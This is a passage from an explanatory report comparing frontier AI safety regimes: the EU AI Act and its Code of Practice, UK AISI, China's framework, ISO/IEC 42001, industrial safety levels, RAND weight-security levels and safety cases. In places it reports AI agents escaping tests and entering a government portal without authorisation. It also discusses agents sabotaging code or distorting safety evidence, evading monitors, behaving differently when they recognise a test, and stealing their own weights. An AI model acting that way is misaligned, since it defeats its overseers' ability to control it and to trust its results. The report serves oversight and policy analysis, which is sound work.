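where *N* is the number of weights in the model and *D* is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in its training data. A model with 100 billion weights and 15 trillion training tokens comes to 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just under the line. With 20 trillion tokens it comes to 1.2 × 10²⁵, and the provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks.

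The provider can then argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, as the reference article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains. Under Commission guidelines from July 2025, a company that modifies another firm's frontier model can also become a provider, roughly when the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original. Fine-tuning a model on a few thousand hospital letters takes far less.

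The experts who drafted the EU's detailed rules for these models assumed that the rules would apply to only about 5–15 providers, according to a statement reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu. They warned that the compute threshold, which covered only a handful of models when the Act passed, might soon be out of date. As computing gets cheaper, more ordinary models will exceed the threshold, while better training methods can produce a dangerous model below it. The NSA's benchmark measures a dangerous capability more directly, but the EU's threshold lets a developer work out in advance, from public information, whether it will have to comply.

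### From risk identification to the Model Report

The Act states these providers' duties briefly. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists four: evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and keep the model secure. The details are in the Safety and Security chapter of the Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote in a process with nearly 1,000 participants (Hill, 2025, *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*).

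Companies can choose whether to sign the Code, but the Act's duties apply to them either way. CSET expects signatories to have less paperwork and more legal certainty than companies that prove their compliance in other ways. In 2025 Meta declined to sign, and xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter.

Suppose a developer that has signed wants to sell a new model in Europe, and the model is good at hacking. The developer first needs a written framework that describes how it will assess and manage risk for all its models. It must review this framework at least every 12 months, according to the law firm BCLP. METR (2025) has published a template, with sections on topics such as when a developer expects its models to reach the next level of risk.

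The developer then identifies the risks of this particular model. The Code names four that every signatory has to consider:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of control over the model
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people on a large scale

The developer also has to look for other risks, for example by considering past incidents and the model's unusual features. For each risk it writes scenarios, such as one in which a criminal gang uses the model to get from an electricity company's billing system into the network that controls its substations.

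The developer estimates how likely and how severe such an attack would be by combining tests of the model with outside information, such as research on how real gangs work. It might run the model against simulated company networks, then ask security experts to judge from the results how much the model would help a gang that already has ordinary hacking tools. The estimate can be a number or a reasoned judgement.

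Next, the developer decides whether the risk is acceptable. The Code is more exact about this step than the NIST framework. For each of the four named risks, the developer defines tiers, mainly by what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be above the model's present level. The developer must explain how it will use the tiers to make its decision, and leave a safety margin for weak tests and for safeguards that work less well than planned.

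Suppose the developer's top cyber tier begins when a model can break into 50% of a set of well-defended test networks, and the new model breaks into 38%. With earlier models, outsiders with better tools scored up to 10 percentage points higher than the developer's testers, and a test of this size could be off by another 5 points. Adding both margins to the model's score gives 53%, so the developer should treat the model as if it had reached the tier.

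If the risk is unacceptable, the developer must add safeguards and assess the model again, or restrict, postpone or withdraw it. BCLP's examples of safeguards from the Code include filtering the training data, changing the model's behaviour, giving access in stages, and providing tools that help other companies reduce the risk in their own products. The developer must also protect the model's weights from theft, including by its own employees, since anyone who steals them can remove most of the other safeguards.

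The Code covers risks from the models that developers use internally as well as the ones they sell, and so do California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, a guide from the policy institute IAPS. The Code therefore applies when an agent escapes from a test before launch, as several did in 2026.

Finally, the developer sends the EU's AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report, which describes the model, the risks, the tests and the safeguards, and explains why the developer concluded that it can go ahead. BCLP says the report is due before the model goes on the market, though the Code lets a developer with good reason send an interim version first and the full one within 15 business days. The developer updates the report at least every six months for its most capable models, with some exceptions. Incident reports have separate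 deadlines.

### How strict is the Code?

The AI Office does not approve the report, so a developer can launch its model without waiting for an answer. But under the Act the Office can afterwards demand documents, test the model itself, and require the provider to restrict or recall it. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Hill reports that enforcement was to begin in August 2026 for new models, and begins in August 2027 for those already on the market in August 2025.

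Developers still set their own tiers, so part of the objection to the NIST framework also applies here. One signatory could set the threshold for its top cyber tier at 50% of the test networks and another at 80%. But unlike users of the NIST framework, signatories must justify their thresholds in writing to a regulator, which can compare them.

CSET considers the chapter a minimum standard that still goes "far beyond current industry practices". ISMS.online, which sells compliance software, notes that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. In the final text (European Commission, 2025), signatories acknowledge that working out how to make these models safe "remains an evolving challenge". A regulator who finds a better test next year can therefore expect developers to use it, so a developer can't be sure today that its tests will be good enough.

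The Code also requires signatories to assign oversight of risk management to a board committee or to one or more independent bodies. In a comparison of company policies, the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, found that Anthropic gives this role to its board and Long-Term Benefit Trust. OpenAI gives it to a board committee that "may reverse a decision", and Google DeepMind relies on governance bodies such as its AGI Safety Council. The institute found no public safety framework for several other companies. A committee that can reverse a launch is a check on the company if its members use that power, but they serve the company that would lose money from the delay.

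### Harmonised standards and the later dates

Under the Act, frontier developers can rely on the Code until a harmonised standard covers the same duties. A harmonised standard is one that a European standards body writes at the Commission's request to support an EU law. So far, the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have concentrated instead on the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems. These systems are used where a failure could seriously harm people's health, safety or rights, such as in hiring, law enforcement and critical infrastructure.

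Those rules also matter to frontier developers, because other companies build high-risk systems from their models. If a Belgian firm sells software that uses a frontier model to control the chlorine dose at waterworks, the firm is the provider of the high-risk system, but it can't describe or test the system properly without information from the model's developer. The Act requires the developer to supply documentation for this purpose.

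If the Belgian firm follows a harmonised standard, the authorities must presume that it meets the corresponding part of the Act unless they have evidence that it doesn't. This is called presumption of conformity. The firm may ignore the standard, but it then has to show by its own methods that it complies with the Act.

The presumption of conformity starts when the European Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal, not when the standards body publishes the standard itself. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission first checks whether the standard accurately reflects the Act.

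The first standard to complete this process is EN 18286, on quality management. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it became applicable for the purposes of the Act on 14 October, after the Commission published its decision, according to Digital Policy Alert. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes the standard's requirements for setting up and maintaining a quality management system, which correspond to Article 17 of the Act. At the Belgian firm, this would include deciding who approves a change to the dosing software, what tests the change must pass and which records to keep.

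The presumption covers only the standard's subject. EN 18286 requires the firm to have a procedure for testing its software, but another article of the Act governs how accurate and robust the software has to be. Standards on subjects such as risk management, cybersecurity and logging are meant to fill these gaps. According to a fact sheet on Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government website, the joint AI committee of CEN and CENELEC has published 18 documents and has 35 in development. The 18 include reports that set no requirements and a standard on the skills of professional AI ethicists, so the count overstates the committee's progress.

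The committee is well behind schedule. A presentation from the Council of the EU shows that the Commission requested the standards in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. The Commission later moved the deadline to August 2026, the month the high-risk rules were due to start. Standards delivered at that deadline would have left companies no time to apply them before the rules began.

CEN and CENELEC responded by shortening their procedure. Normally, national members comment on a draft and later hold a formal vote. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that a draft with enough support at the comment stage can now skip the formal vote, and the committee deals with any remaining comments in the next version. The two bodies call this exceptional and temporary. It saves months, but firms may design their procedures around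 a text that the committee already plans to revise.

The EU then postponed the rules themselves. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026 and moved the high-risk dates, as the National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*:

| Kind of high-risk system | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Systems for sensitive uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, policing and the water supply | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
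| AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The Belgian firm therefore has more than 13 months between the start of the presumption for EN 18286 and the day its duties begin. People who drink the water must wait another 16 months for the Act's protection, although existing laws on water quality still apply. The delay is easy to justify for firms that had no standards to follow. Another delay would be harder to justify, even if the remaining standards are late again, because the Act itself sets the duties and a firm can meet them without a standard, at greater expense.

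### Britain's preference for best practice

Britain has no law on frontier AI safety. Before its AI summit in November 2023, the UK government encouraged frontier developers to publish their safety policies, according to its *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*. It has relied on cooperation since then.

On 22 September 2026 the prime minister committed Britain to working towards principles and standards for developing the most capable AI systems securely and with appropriate transparency. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) set out its part in this on 12 October in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026). AISI argues that progress in AI has outpaced several of the practices developers use to manage risk and oversee their systems. It is particularly concerned about risks that now appear during development, before a model reaches any customer. It wants to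 work with developers and others on the most urgently needed technical practices and controls.

Some recent research by the AI Security Institute (AISI) concerns controls at this stage. Its blog page, *Updates on AISI's work*, lists a July study in which its specialists attacked the monitors that frontier companies use on their own models. If an agent had been evading such a monitor for months while helping to write the company's software, a test just before release would come too late to reveal it.

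AISI says it is "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers". It hopes to contribute its expertise to an industry-wide effort to develop best practice, which could later inform formal technical standards. Starting with voluntary practice makes sense while the methods are new. If Parliament had required a particular kind of monitor in 2024, companies might still have to install it after researchers had found ways around it. Developers may also be more open with a partner than with an inspector who can fine them.

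*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release, but notes that it can't compel any company to share a model. AISI's access depends on the US government as well as the companies' goodwill. *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the US government had blocked testing bodies outside the United States from accessing new frontier models. By 12 October AISI was testing new frontier models again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The British government said this followed work with developers and the US government.

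The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wants Parliament to act. Its report *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, identifies ten gaps in Britain's arrangements, including the lack of a definition of acceptable risk, a legal power to obtain models, compulsory incident reports and a power to stop a release. Like AISI, the committee is concerned about what happens inside companies before release, but it wants enforceable containment rules. It argues that the government, accountable to Parliament, should decide which risks society accepts.

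The committee is right that voluntary cooperation can't settle a disagreement. If AISI thought a model was too dangerous to release and its developer disagreed, AISI could only publish its view. But a legal power to obtain models would help less than it seems, because most leading developers, as the committee notes, are based in the United States and China, beyond Britain's jurisdiction. Britain could ban the sale of models AISI hadn't tested, but it couldn't make a company hand over a model if the US government forbade it. The ban would then probably leave British users without the model.

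The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) describes the government's narrower plan to "explore" additions to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which concerns essential services such as hospitals and utilities. The additions could cover loss of control and the reporting of serious AI incidents and near misses. Muncaster quotes Carla Baker of the security company Palo Alto Networks, who said the success of such reporting would depend on which organisations it covers and how the law defines an incident. She added that it would have little effect unless someone was monitoring what agents do as they run. Her company sells security monitoring, but the case she cited supports her point, since it took months for anyone to detect and disclose that an OpenAI agent had got into Australia's Medicare portal.

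### China's framework and its standards committee

China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, released in September 2025, is closer to the NIST framework than to the AI Act. It describes nearly 30 risks, pairs them with technical countermeasures and is not binding. Its authors include the standards committee TC260, which writes many of China's technical standards for AI, and the country's computer emergency response centre. Both come under the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's most powerful internet regulator. According to *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025), experts from leading universities and companies, including Alibaba and Huawei, also contributed.

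China's binding AI rules have mainly aimed at political control of information, which remains a concern in the framework. The new version goes further than the first on several other risks, including unemployment, openly available models and weapons of mass destruction. It warns that extremists could use AI to obtain knowledge about weapons, and recommends excluding sensitive material on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons from training data.

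The framework lists preventing loss of control first among its principles for trustworthy AI. Developers should build in human control at critical stages so that people keep the final decision, and provide circuit breakers and "one-click control" for "extreme situations". China Daily (2025) reports that Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, called the shift from preventing risks to keeping technology under human control a "major leap". In a commentary on the regulator's website, he wrote that the framework is meant to protect, among other things, the long-term survival of humanity.

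Sheehan and Singer describe no separate rules for agents. An agent that runs a waterworks overnight would fall under the general provisions on human control, which leave much unspecified. A one-click control is useful only if someone is available to use it. The framework also has no equivalent of the US definition of a control incident, from which an operator could learn what to look for.

The framework's treatment of open models is also thin. Chinese companies release many of the leading ones, and the framework acknowledges that a flaw in one can spread to every product built on it and that criminals could retrain it. The only countermeasure it proposes is to strengthen the assessment of how flaws spread, a response that Sheehan and Singer call unsatisfying. The American pre-release framework, however, leaves out open models entirely.

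The framework decides how much caution a system needs by grading how intelligent it is, what people use it for and how many people it reaches. Each sector's regulators are supposed to adapt this scheme. A chatbot that recommends films to 100 million people would score high on reach but low on use, while software that controls a single dam would score the reverse. Ten days after releasing the framework, TC260 invited organisations to help turn the grading scheme into a formal standard.

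TC260 differs from NIST mainly in its speed. In January 2025, four months after the first version of its framework, it published a draft plan for the necessary standards, and some of them were in force by that October. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, from a European project that follows Chinese standards, notes that the new version also has guidelines for each stage of an AI system's life, which gives TC260 more material for standards.

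The prefix of a Chinese national standard shows whether it is mandatory ("GB") or recommended ("GB/T"). The standard for labelling AI-generated content, GB 45438, is mandatory. The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), numbered GB/T 45654, sets basic safety requirements for generative AI services. It took effect on 1 November 2025 and is formally voluntary. Companies still have good reason to follow it, because China requires many public chatbots to pass a safety assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration before launch, and a standard from the regulator's own committee is the obvious guide to what the assessors expect.

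These requirements can include the pass marks that NIST avoids. The standard's predecessor, a 2024 TC260 technical document, called for a model to refuse at least 95% of test questions it should not answer and no more than 5% of those it should. Most of the forbidden subjects were political or social. Assessors can easily count refusals, but nobody has an equally simple test for whether a model would evade human control. For that risk, the framework offers principles rather than numerical thresholds.

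Sheehan and Singer think Framework 2.0 is aimed mainly at a domestic audience, although its official English translation and calls for international cooperation could suggest that it is mainly diplomacy. The regulator released it during a national cybersecurity week instead of at the United Nations the week after, and the first version led to Chinese standards. But they also judge that Beijing currently gives more weight to developing AI than to its risks, and that China's testing of frontier risks lags behind that of the United States. The labelling standards show that TC260 can act quickly on a subject the party cares about, but they are weak evidence that it will act as quickly on loss of control.

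### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows

ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. It sets requirements for an AI management system, which is not a piece of software but the policies, roles and procedures with which an organisation runs its AI work. Among other things, the organisation has to:

- adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities
- assess the risks of its AI systems and their impact on people and society
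- choose controls, using a list of 38 in the standard, and justify leaving any out
- carry out internal audits, have its leaders review the results, and correct what went wrong

An organisation that wants a certificate hires a certification body, whose auditors read the organisation's documents, interview staff and examine a sample of records. A certificate usually lasts three years, with a smaller audit each year. It may cover only some of a company's products, so a customer should read the statement of scope before relying on it.

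Suppose two developers each have a rule for releasing models. The first allows a release if the model succeeds in less than 80% of simulated cyberattacks, and its latest model scored 71%. The second sets the limit at 20%, but its staff skipped the required sign-off and released a model that scored 25%. An auditor would probably find that the first developer follows its procedures and the second does not, even though the second developer's model is much less dangerous on this test.

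The auditors' certificate shows that an organisation has a management system, that its people use it and that an outsider has looked at it. This has some value, because a company that keeps no records can't learn from its near misses. But the standard doesn't set a maximum level of risk, and the auditors don't test whether a model can make a weapon or escape from a test environment. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained the certificate, and its models were among those that escaped in 2026. The escapes don't prove that the auditors made a mistake, because the certificate doesn't cover how models behave.

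Several related documents from ISO and IEC add detail:

| Document | What it adds |
|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 22989 | Common definitions of AI terms |
| ISO/IEC 23894 | Guidance on managing AI risks, based on ISO 31000 |
| ISO/IEC 42005 | Guidance on assessing an AI system's impact on people and society |
| ISO/IEC 42006 | Requirements for the bodies that audit and certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001 |
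| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | A technical report on using AI in functions that keep machinery safe |

ISO/IEC 42006 makes the certificates easier to compare because it specifies what auditors must know and how they should work. The technical report is the most relevant to operators of waterworks or railways, but it describes methods and problems instead of setting requirements. A buyer could not conclude from any of the five documents that a frontier model is safe.

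The EU also decided that ISO/IEC 42001 was not enough for its purposes. The international standard lets an organisation pursue its own objectives, whereas the AI Act's quality management duty is meant to ensure that each high-risk system complies with the law. EN 18286 therefore covers similar topics but incorporates the Act's requirements. A company with the ISO certificate can reuse many of its procedures, but the certificate doesn't give it the presumption of conformity.

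### One set of tests or several

A developer that sells its models worldwide could end up running similar tests for several governments. CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic policy, warns of overlapping national evaluations with confusing standards. Two governments asking the same question may also get different answers because their methods differ. For example, an agent may look harmless if one government gives it an hour to work on a simulated attack, but dangerous if the other gives it a day.

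Government testing institutes work together through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, Britain, the EU, Japan, Kenya and Singapore. In July 2026 the network completed its first guidance on best practice in evaluation, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). China is not a member, so the guidance does not directly reach the Chinese developers of many of the leading open models.

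Agreement on how to test would still leave each government to decide which results are acceptable. The House of Commons committee has asked for evidence on how Britain could use its G20 presidency in 2027 to secure a global convention on AI safety, where governments could discuss such limits. For now, the four approaches differ as follows:

| | Legal force | Risks covered | Thresholds | Who checks |
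|---|---|---|---|---|
| **European Union** | Duties in the AI Act are binding; the Code of Practice and harmonised standards are voluntary ways to meet them | For frontier models: weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation and any other systemic risk the developer finds | 10²⁵ FLOP for coverage; developers set their own risk tiers | The developer, in many cases with outside evaluators; the AI Office can investigate and the Commission can fine |
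| **Britain** | None for frontier developers; best practice is voluntary | Mainly security risks and loss of control, including during development | No public limits on acceptable risk | UK AISI, if it can get access to the model |
| **China** | Framework 2.0 is voluntary; GB standards bind; GB/T standards are recommended but can matter for registration | Political content first; also weapons, loss of control, open models and social effects | Grading by intelligence, use and scale; numerical pass marks for content | The Cyberspace Administration, for public services that must register; nobody specifically for the framework |
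| **ISO/IEC 42001** | Voluntary, unless a contract or law requires it | Whatever AI risks the organisation identifies | None; the organisation sets its own | A certification body that the organisation hires |

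## What would a high-assurance safety level for a frontier model require?

A high-assurance safety level is a defined grade of safety that a developer must support with strong evidence, because a failure would be severe. Engineers who build chemical plants, railways and aircraft have used fixed safety grades for decades, and AI companies have partly copied this approach. But an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate sets no maximum level of risk, and under the EU Code each developer defines its own tiers.

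### Levels in older industries

IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, has four safety integrity levels (SILs). A SIL applies to a single safety function, such as closing a valve when the pressure in a tank gets too high. Engineers rate functions that act only in an emergency by their average chance of failing when needed. They rate functions that work all the time, such as the signalling on a busy railway, by dangerous failures per hour.

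| Level | Chance of failing when needed | Dangerous failures per hour, if always working |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

A signalling function at the weakest end of SIL 4 would fail dangerously about once in 11,400 years.

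The emergency figures depend heavily on how often staff test the equipment. If a valve sticks unnoticed at a rate of λ times a year and staff test it every *T* years, its average chance of being stuck when needed is about λ*T*/2. With λ = 0.01, a yearly test gives 0.005, in the SIL 2 band, while testing the same valve monthly gives about 0.0004, in the SIL 3 band.

This arithmetic suits parts that wear out, but software fails because of design mistakes, which can stay hidden for years until particular circumstances trigger them. IEC 61508 therefore also sets requirements for how engineers develop a system, and these get stricter with each level. At SIL 1 an independent person can assess the result, while SIL 4 calls for an independent organisation. At SIL 4 the standard also highly recommends formal methods, which use mathematics to specify and check what the software does.

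Aviation has five design assurance levels, which depend on the worst effect a failure could have. The software standard DO-178C lists the objectives a developer must meet at each level, and regulators separately limit how often the whole system may fail.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Highest acceptable rate per flight hour | Software objectives | Objectives that need an independent check |
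|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, usually the loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ | 71 | 30 |
| B | Hazardous, with serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 10⁻⁷ | 69 | 18 |
| C | Major, with possible injuries and a much heavier workload for the crew | 10⁻⁵ | 62 | 5 |
| D | Minor | 10⁻³ | 26 | 2 |
| E | None | No limit | 0 | 0 |

The testing requirements also get stricter. Suppose a program deploys an aircraft's thrust reversers if the pilot requests it and either the left or the right wheels are on the ground. At Level B, two tests of this decision are enough, one in which the reversers deploy and one in which they don't. At Level A, the tests must show that each of the three conditions can change the outcome by itself, which takes at least four tests.

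A higher level in either industry demands both a lower failure rate and stricter evidence about how people built the system. That evidence is harder to require for AI. The program that runs a frontier model contains few decisions like the one about the thrust reversers, and nearly all the model's behaviour comes from billions of weights that nobody wrote to meet a requirement. A developer could pass every Level A test of the program and learn almost nothing about what the model will do. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 advises against using AI even to correct faults at SIL 2 and above.

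### The levels that AI companies use

Anthropic introduced its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) in 2023, modelling them loosely on the safety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous microbes. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, explains that the original policy paired each level of capability with the safeguards it would need. ASL-2 covered the models of the time, and ASL-3 covered models that could significantly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse.

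In October 2024 Anthropic redefined an AI Safety Level (ASL) as a set of safeguards, where the term had previously also referred to the models themselves. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now uses ASLs only for safeguards the company already has in place. For future models, it describes the argument a developer should be able to make about the risk instead of listing fixed controls, an approach Anthropic found "overly rigid".

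OpenAI rates its models in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) reproduces the definitions. In biology, a model is "High" if it gives a novice meaningful help in making a known biological threat. It is "Critical" if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one, or can complete the laboratory work for a biological threat without human intervention. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical model needs them during development.

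OpenAI's "Critical" rating describes how dangerous a model could be without safeguards, whereas SIL 3 limits how often a safety function may fail. OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk but doesn't specify what failure rate would be sufficient.

### Theft of the model

A thief who has a model's weights can remove most of its other safeguards. In 2024 the American research organisation RAND defined five security levels for model weights, each by the attacker a developer should be able to withstand:

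| Level | Attacker | RAND's rough picture of the attacker's resources |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals who see an opportunity | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state cyber agencies, in a standard operation | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
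| SL5 | The most capable of these agencies, in a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

To reach SL5, a developer would have to keep the weights on an isolated network in a guarded building, and keep them encrypted even while the model runs. It would have to check its hardware for tampering, starting at the factory. It would also have to assume that a foreign agency had recruited one of its engineers, so no single person could have enough access to steal the weights.

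SL5 would be very inconvenient for researchers, who are used to copying models between machines, installing new software and working from home. It would end most of that. It would also restrict the model's connection to the outside world. Suppose the weights take up one terabyte and can leave only through the channel that carries the model's answers. Sending a million simultaneous users 50 tokens a second each, at four bytes per token, requires a channel of 200 megabytes a second. A thief who took over that channel could get all the weights out in about 83 minutes. If the model served only 1,000 researchers, the channel could be a thousand times narrower and the theft would take about 58 days, which gives the developer a much better chance of noticing. SL5 is therefore more realistic for a model that a company keeps to itself than for one it sells to the public.

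RAND called SL5 "currently not possible", and *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), an unofficial summary of the company's announcement, repeats that judgement. Anthropic's recommendations for the industry stop one level lower. The company thinks a model that could replace scarce experts in designing new biological weapons, or that dramatically speeds up AI research, would probably need security "roughly in line with RAND SL4". Anthropic does not commit to reaching that level unilaterally.

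The available evidence about security consists mostly of developers' descriptions of their own controls. Anthropic (2026) lists the controls it planned for ASL-3, including approval by several people before anyone gets access to the weights, simulated break-ins by outside specialists, and fake weights as bait for intruders. But ASL-3 is not designed to protect against sophisticated insiders or insiders working for a state. A state agency that wanted the weights would probably try to recruit an employee, so ASL-3 falls well short of SL4.

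Outsiders would learn more from test results than from lists of controls, such as how often the hired specialists reached the weights and how long it took anyone to notice. Developers have a fair reason to keep some of this secret, but without it outsiders cannot place them on RAND's scale with much confidence. The absence of a known theft is weak evidence of security, because the attackers SL5 is meant to stop would try not to leave traces.

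### Misuse by people

For misuse, Anthropic's standard requires a strong argument that using the model will not make individuals and small teams significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm. A developer can try to show that the model can't help them cause such harm, or that its safeguards would stop it from helping.

*Frontier Capability Assessments*, from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, describes three ways to test capability. The one that takes the fewest resources is to compare the new model with an older one that the developer has already judged safe. If the new model scores consistently lower on biology benchmarks, for instance, it is probably no more dangerous. The second is to test for a bottleneck skill, such as laboratory technique, which experts believe novices need to succeed but lack. The third is to simulate much of an attack. Some novices attempt a harmless version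 of the steps with the model's help and others without it, and the difference in their success rates shows how much the model adds.

The simulation gives the most direct evidence because it doesn't depend on experts having picked the right bottleneck. But it is slow and expensive, and its participants may be less determined than a real attacker.

Once a model can give attackers serious help, the safety argument has to rest on safeguards. Anthropic's plan for ASL-3 had four layers: control over who gets access, filters that check requests and answers as they appear, slower analysis afterwards, and a rapid response to new jailbreaks. Hired attackers and bug bounties, which pay outsiders to report weaknesses, provide evidence of how hard the layers are to get through. This evidence goes out of date quickly because attackers learn and the model changes.

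A developer also needs evidence that the safeguards are switched on. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that filters against help with biological weapons did not run on a large set of contractor conversations from May 2025 to April 2026. This may have done no harm, since contractors are a much smaller group than the public and more is known about them. But Anthropic failed to notice for eleven months, and a study of how well the filters block jailbreaks would not have revealed the problem.

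The filter's failure was hidden, like the stuck valve's. Plant operators test at fixed intervals to find such failures, and an AI developer could do the same by sending a known forbidden request through every route to the model each day and checking that the filter blocks it. A high-assurance level should require these tests, which would cost very little.

### Harmful action by the model itself

The third danger is sabotage by a company's own AI agents, which could happen without a thief or a malicious user. These agents write much of the company's software and help train and test later models, so they may have opportunities to insert hidden flaws or distort the evidence about those models' safety. Anthropic's standard for this danger is a strong argument that its AI systems will not carry out sabotage that irreversibly and substantially raises the odds of a later global catastrophe.

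As evidence, the developer can test whether the model is able to carry out sabotage unnoticed, look for signs that it tends to deceive or manipulate people, and show that monitoring, code review and restricted access would catch or contain an attempt. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) judged the risk from the company's models to be "very low, but not fully negligible". By August 2026, Anthropic had raised its rating from "very low" to "low".

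Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it may be in a test, makes good behaviour hard to interpret. If a model behaves well in 10,000 tests that it can distinguish from real work, the results mainly show how it behaves in tests. Aviation's assurance levels have no counterpart to this problem, since a faulty flight computer doesn't change its behaviour because it is being inspected. Anthropic also warns that AI systems might eventually do much of the research behind a risk assessment, in which case the developer must consider whether those systems have manipulated the evidence.

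There is also little independent evidence. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on the company's internal report, and called the review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto publication but removed nothing, and METR expects to work under different terms in future.

Theft and harmful action can also overlap, because an agent with access to its own weights could steal them. Anthropic therefore counts AI systems among the insiders it must guard against.

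### How a safety case works

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain made offshore oil operators write them after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. The method suits frontier models because it doesn't prescribe particular safeguards. The developer has to state its claims and justify them, and critics can challenge specific steps in the argument.

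Here is an invented and much simplified case for an agent that writes software inside an AI company:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | Over the next six months, the agent will not cause serious and lasting damage inside the company |
| Argument A | The agent isn't capable of sabotage that takes weeks of undetected work |
| Evidence for A | It completed only 11 of 40 long tasks that need similar skills |
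| Argument B | If it tried, the company would stop it in time |
| Evidence for B | Monitors and human reviewers caught 57 of 60 acts of sabotage that testers planted |
| Objection to A | Outside testers gave the agent better tools, and it completed 34 of the 40 tasks |

Suppose the company had estimated a 10% chance that Argument A is wrong. Its reviewers missed 3 of 60 planted acts, or 5%. The chance that an attempt at sabotage would succeed was then 10% × 5%, or 0.5%. The objection defeats Argument A, so the company can no longer multiply by 10%, and the chance rises to about 5%.

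Even 5% is probably too low. The testers designed their 60 acts of sabotage to imitate an agent that could do 11 of the tasks, and an agent that can do 34 might hide its work better. An objection to one argument can therefore weaken another that looked independent. The company could repeat the monitoring test with the stronger set-up, remove the agent's access to the company's most sensitive systems, or claim less, for example that the agent is safe for a two-week trial. The next section covers the statistical question of how many planted acts would be enough.

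Real capability tests face the same objection. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks to get a quick upper bound on the model's abilities, but the tasks were too easy to provide one. METR still judged that Mythos 5 was probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but it had to rely partly on other information. As models improve, arguments based on what they cannot do need harder tests.

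Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) shows how large a real case can become. The part on harmful action by models has eight main claims, two of which rest on four numbered claims each. One claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Another is that the company would probably mitigate catastrophic harm from the kinds of misalignment it knows about. Anthropic also lists ways it could be wrong. For example, the models may have stronger covert capabilities or more evaluation awareness than it believes.

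Publishing the argument helps only if someone examines it. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* covers the February 2026 edition, which concluded that the risk of catastrophe from models automating research was very low. The reviewers wrote that they "do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion". In a regulated industry, a regulator could delay a licence over such a finding, but Anthropic did not need METR's approval.

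### Where the company thresholds stand

Anthropic originally promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. On 24 February 2026 it replaced that promise with narrower ones. It now commits to delay in two situations, both of which involve "highly capable" models, its term for those that cross its threshold for automated AI research:

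- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is about to.
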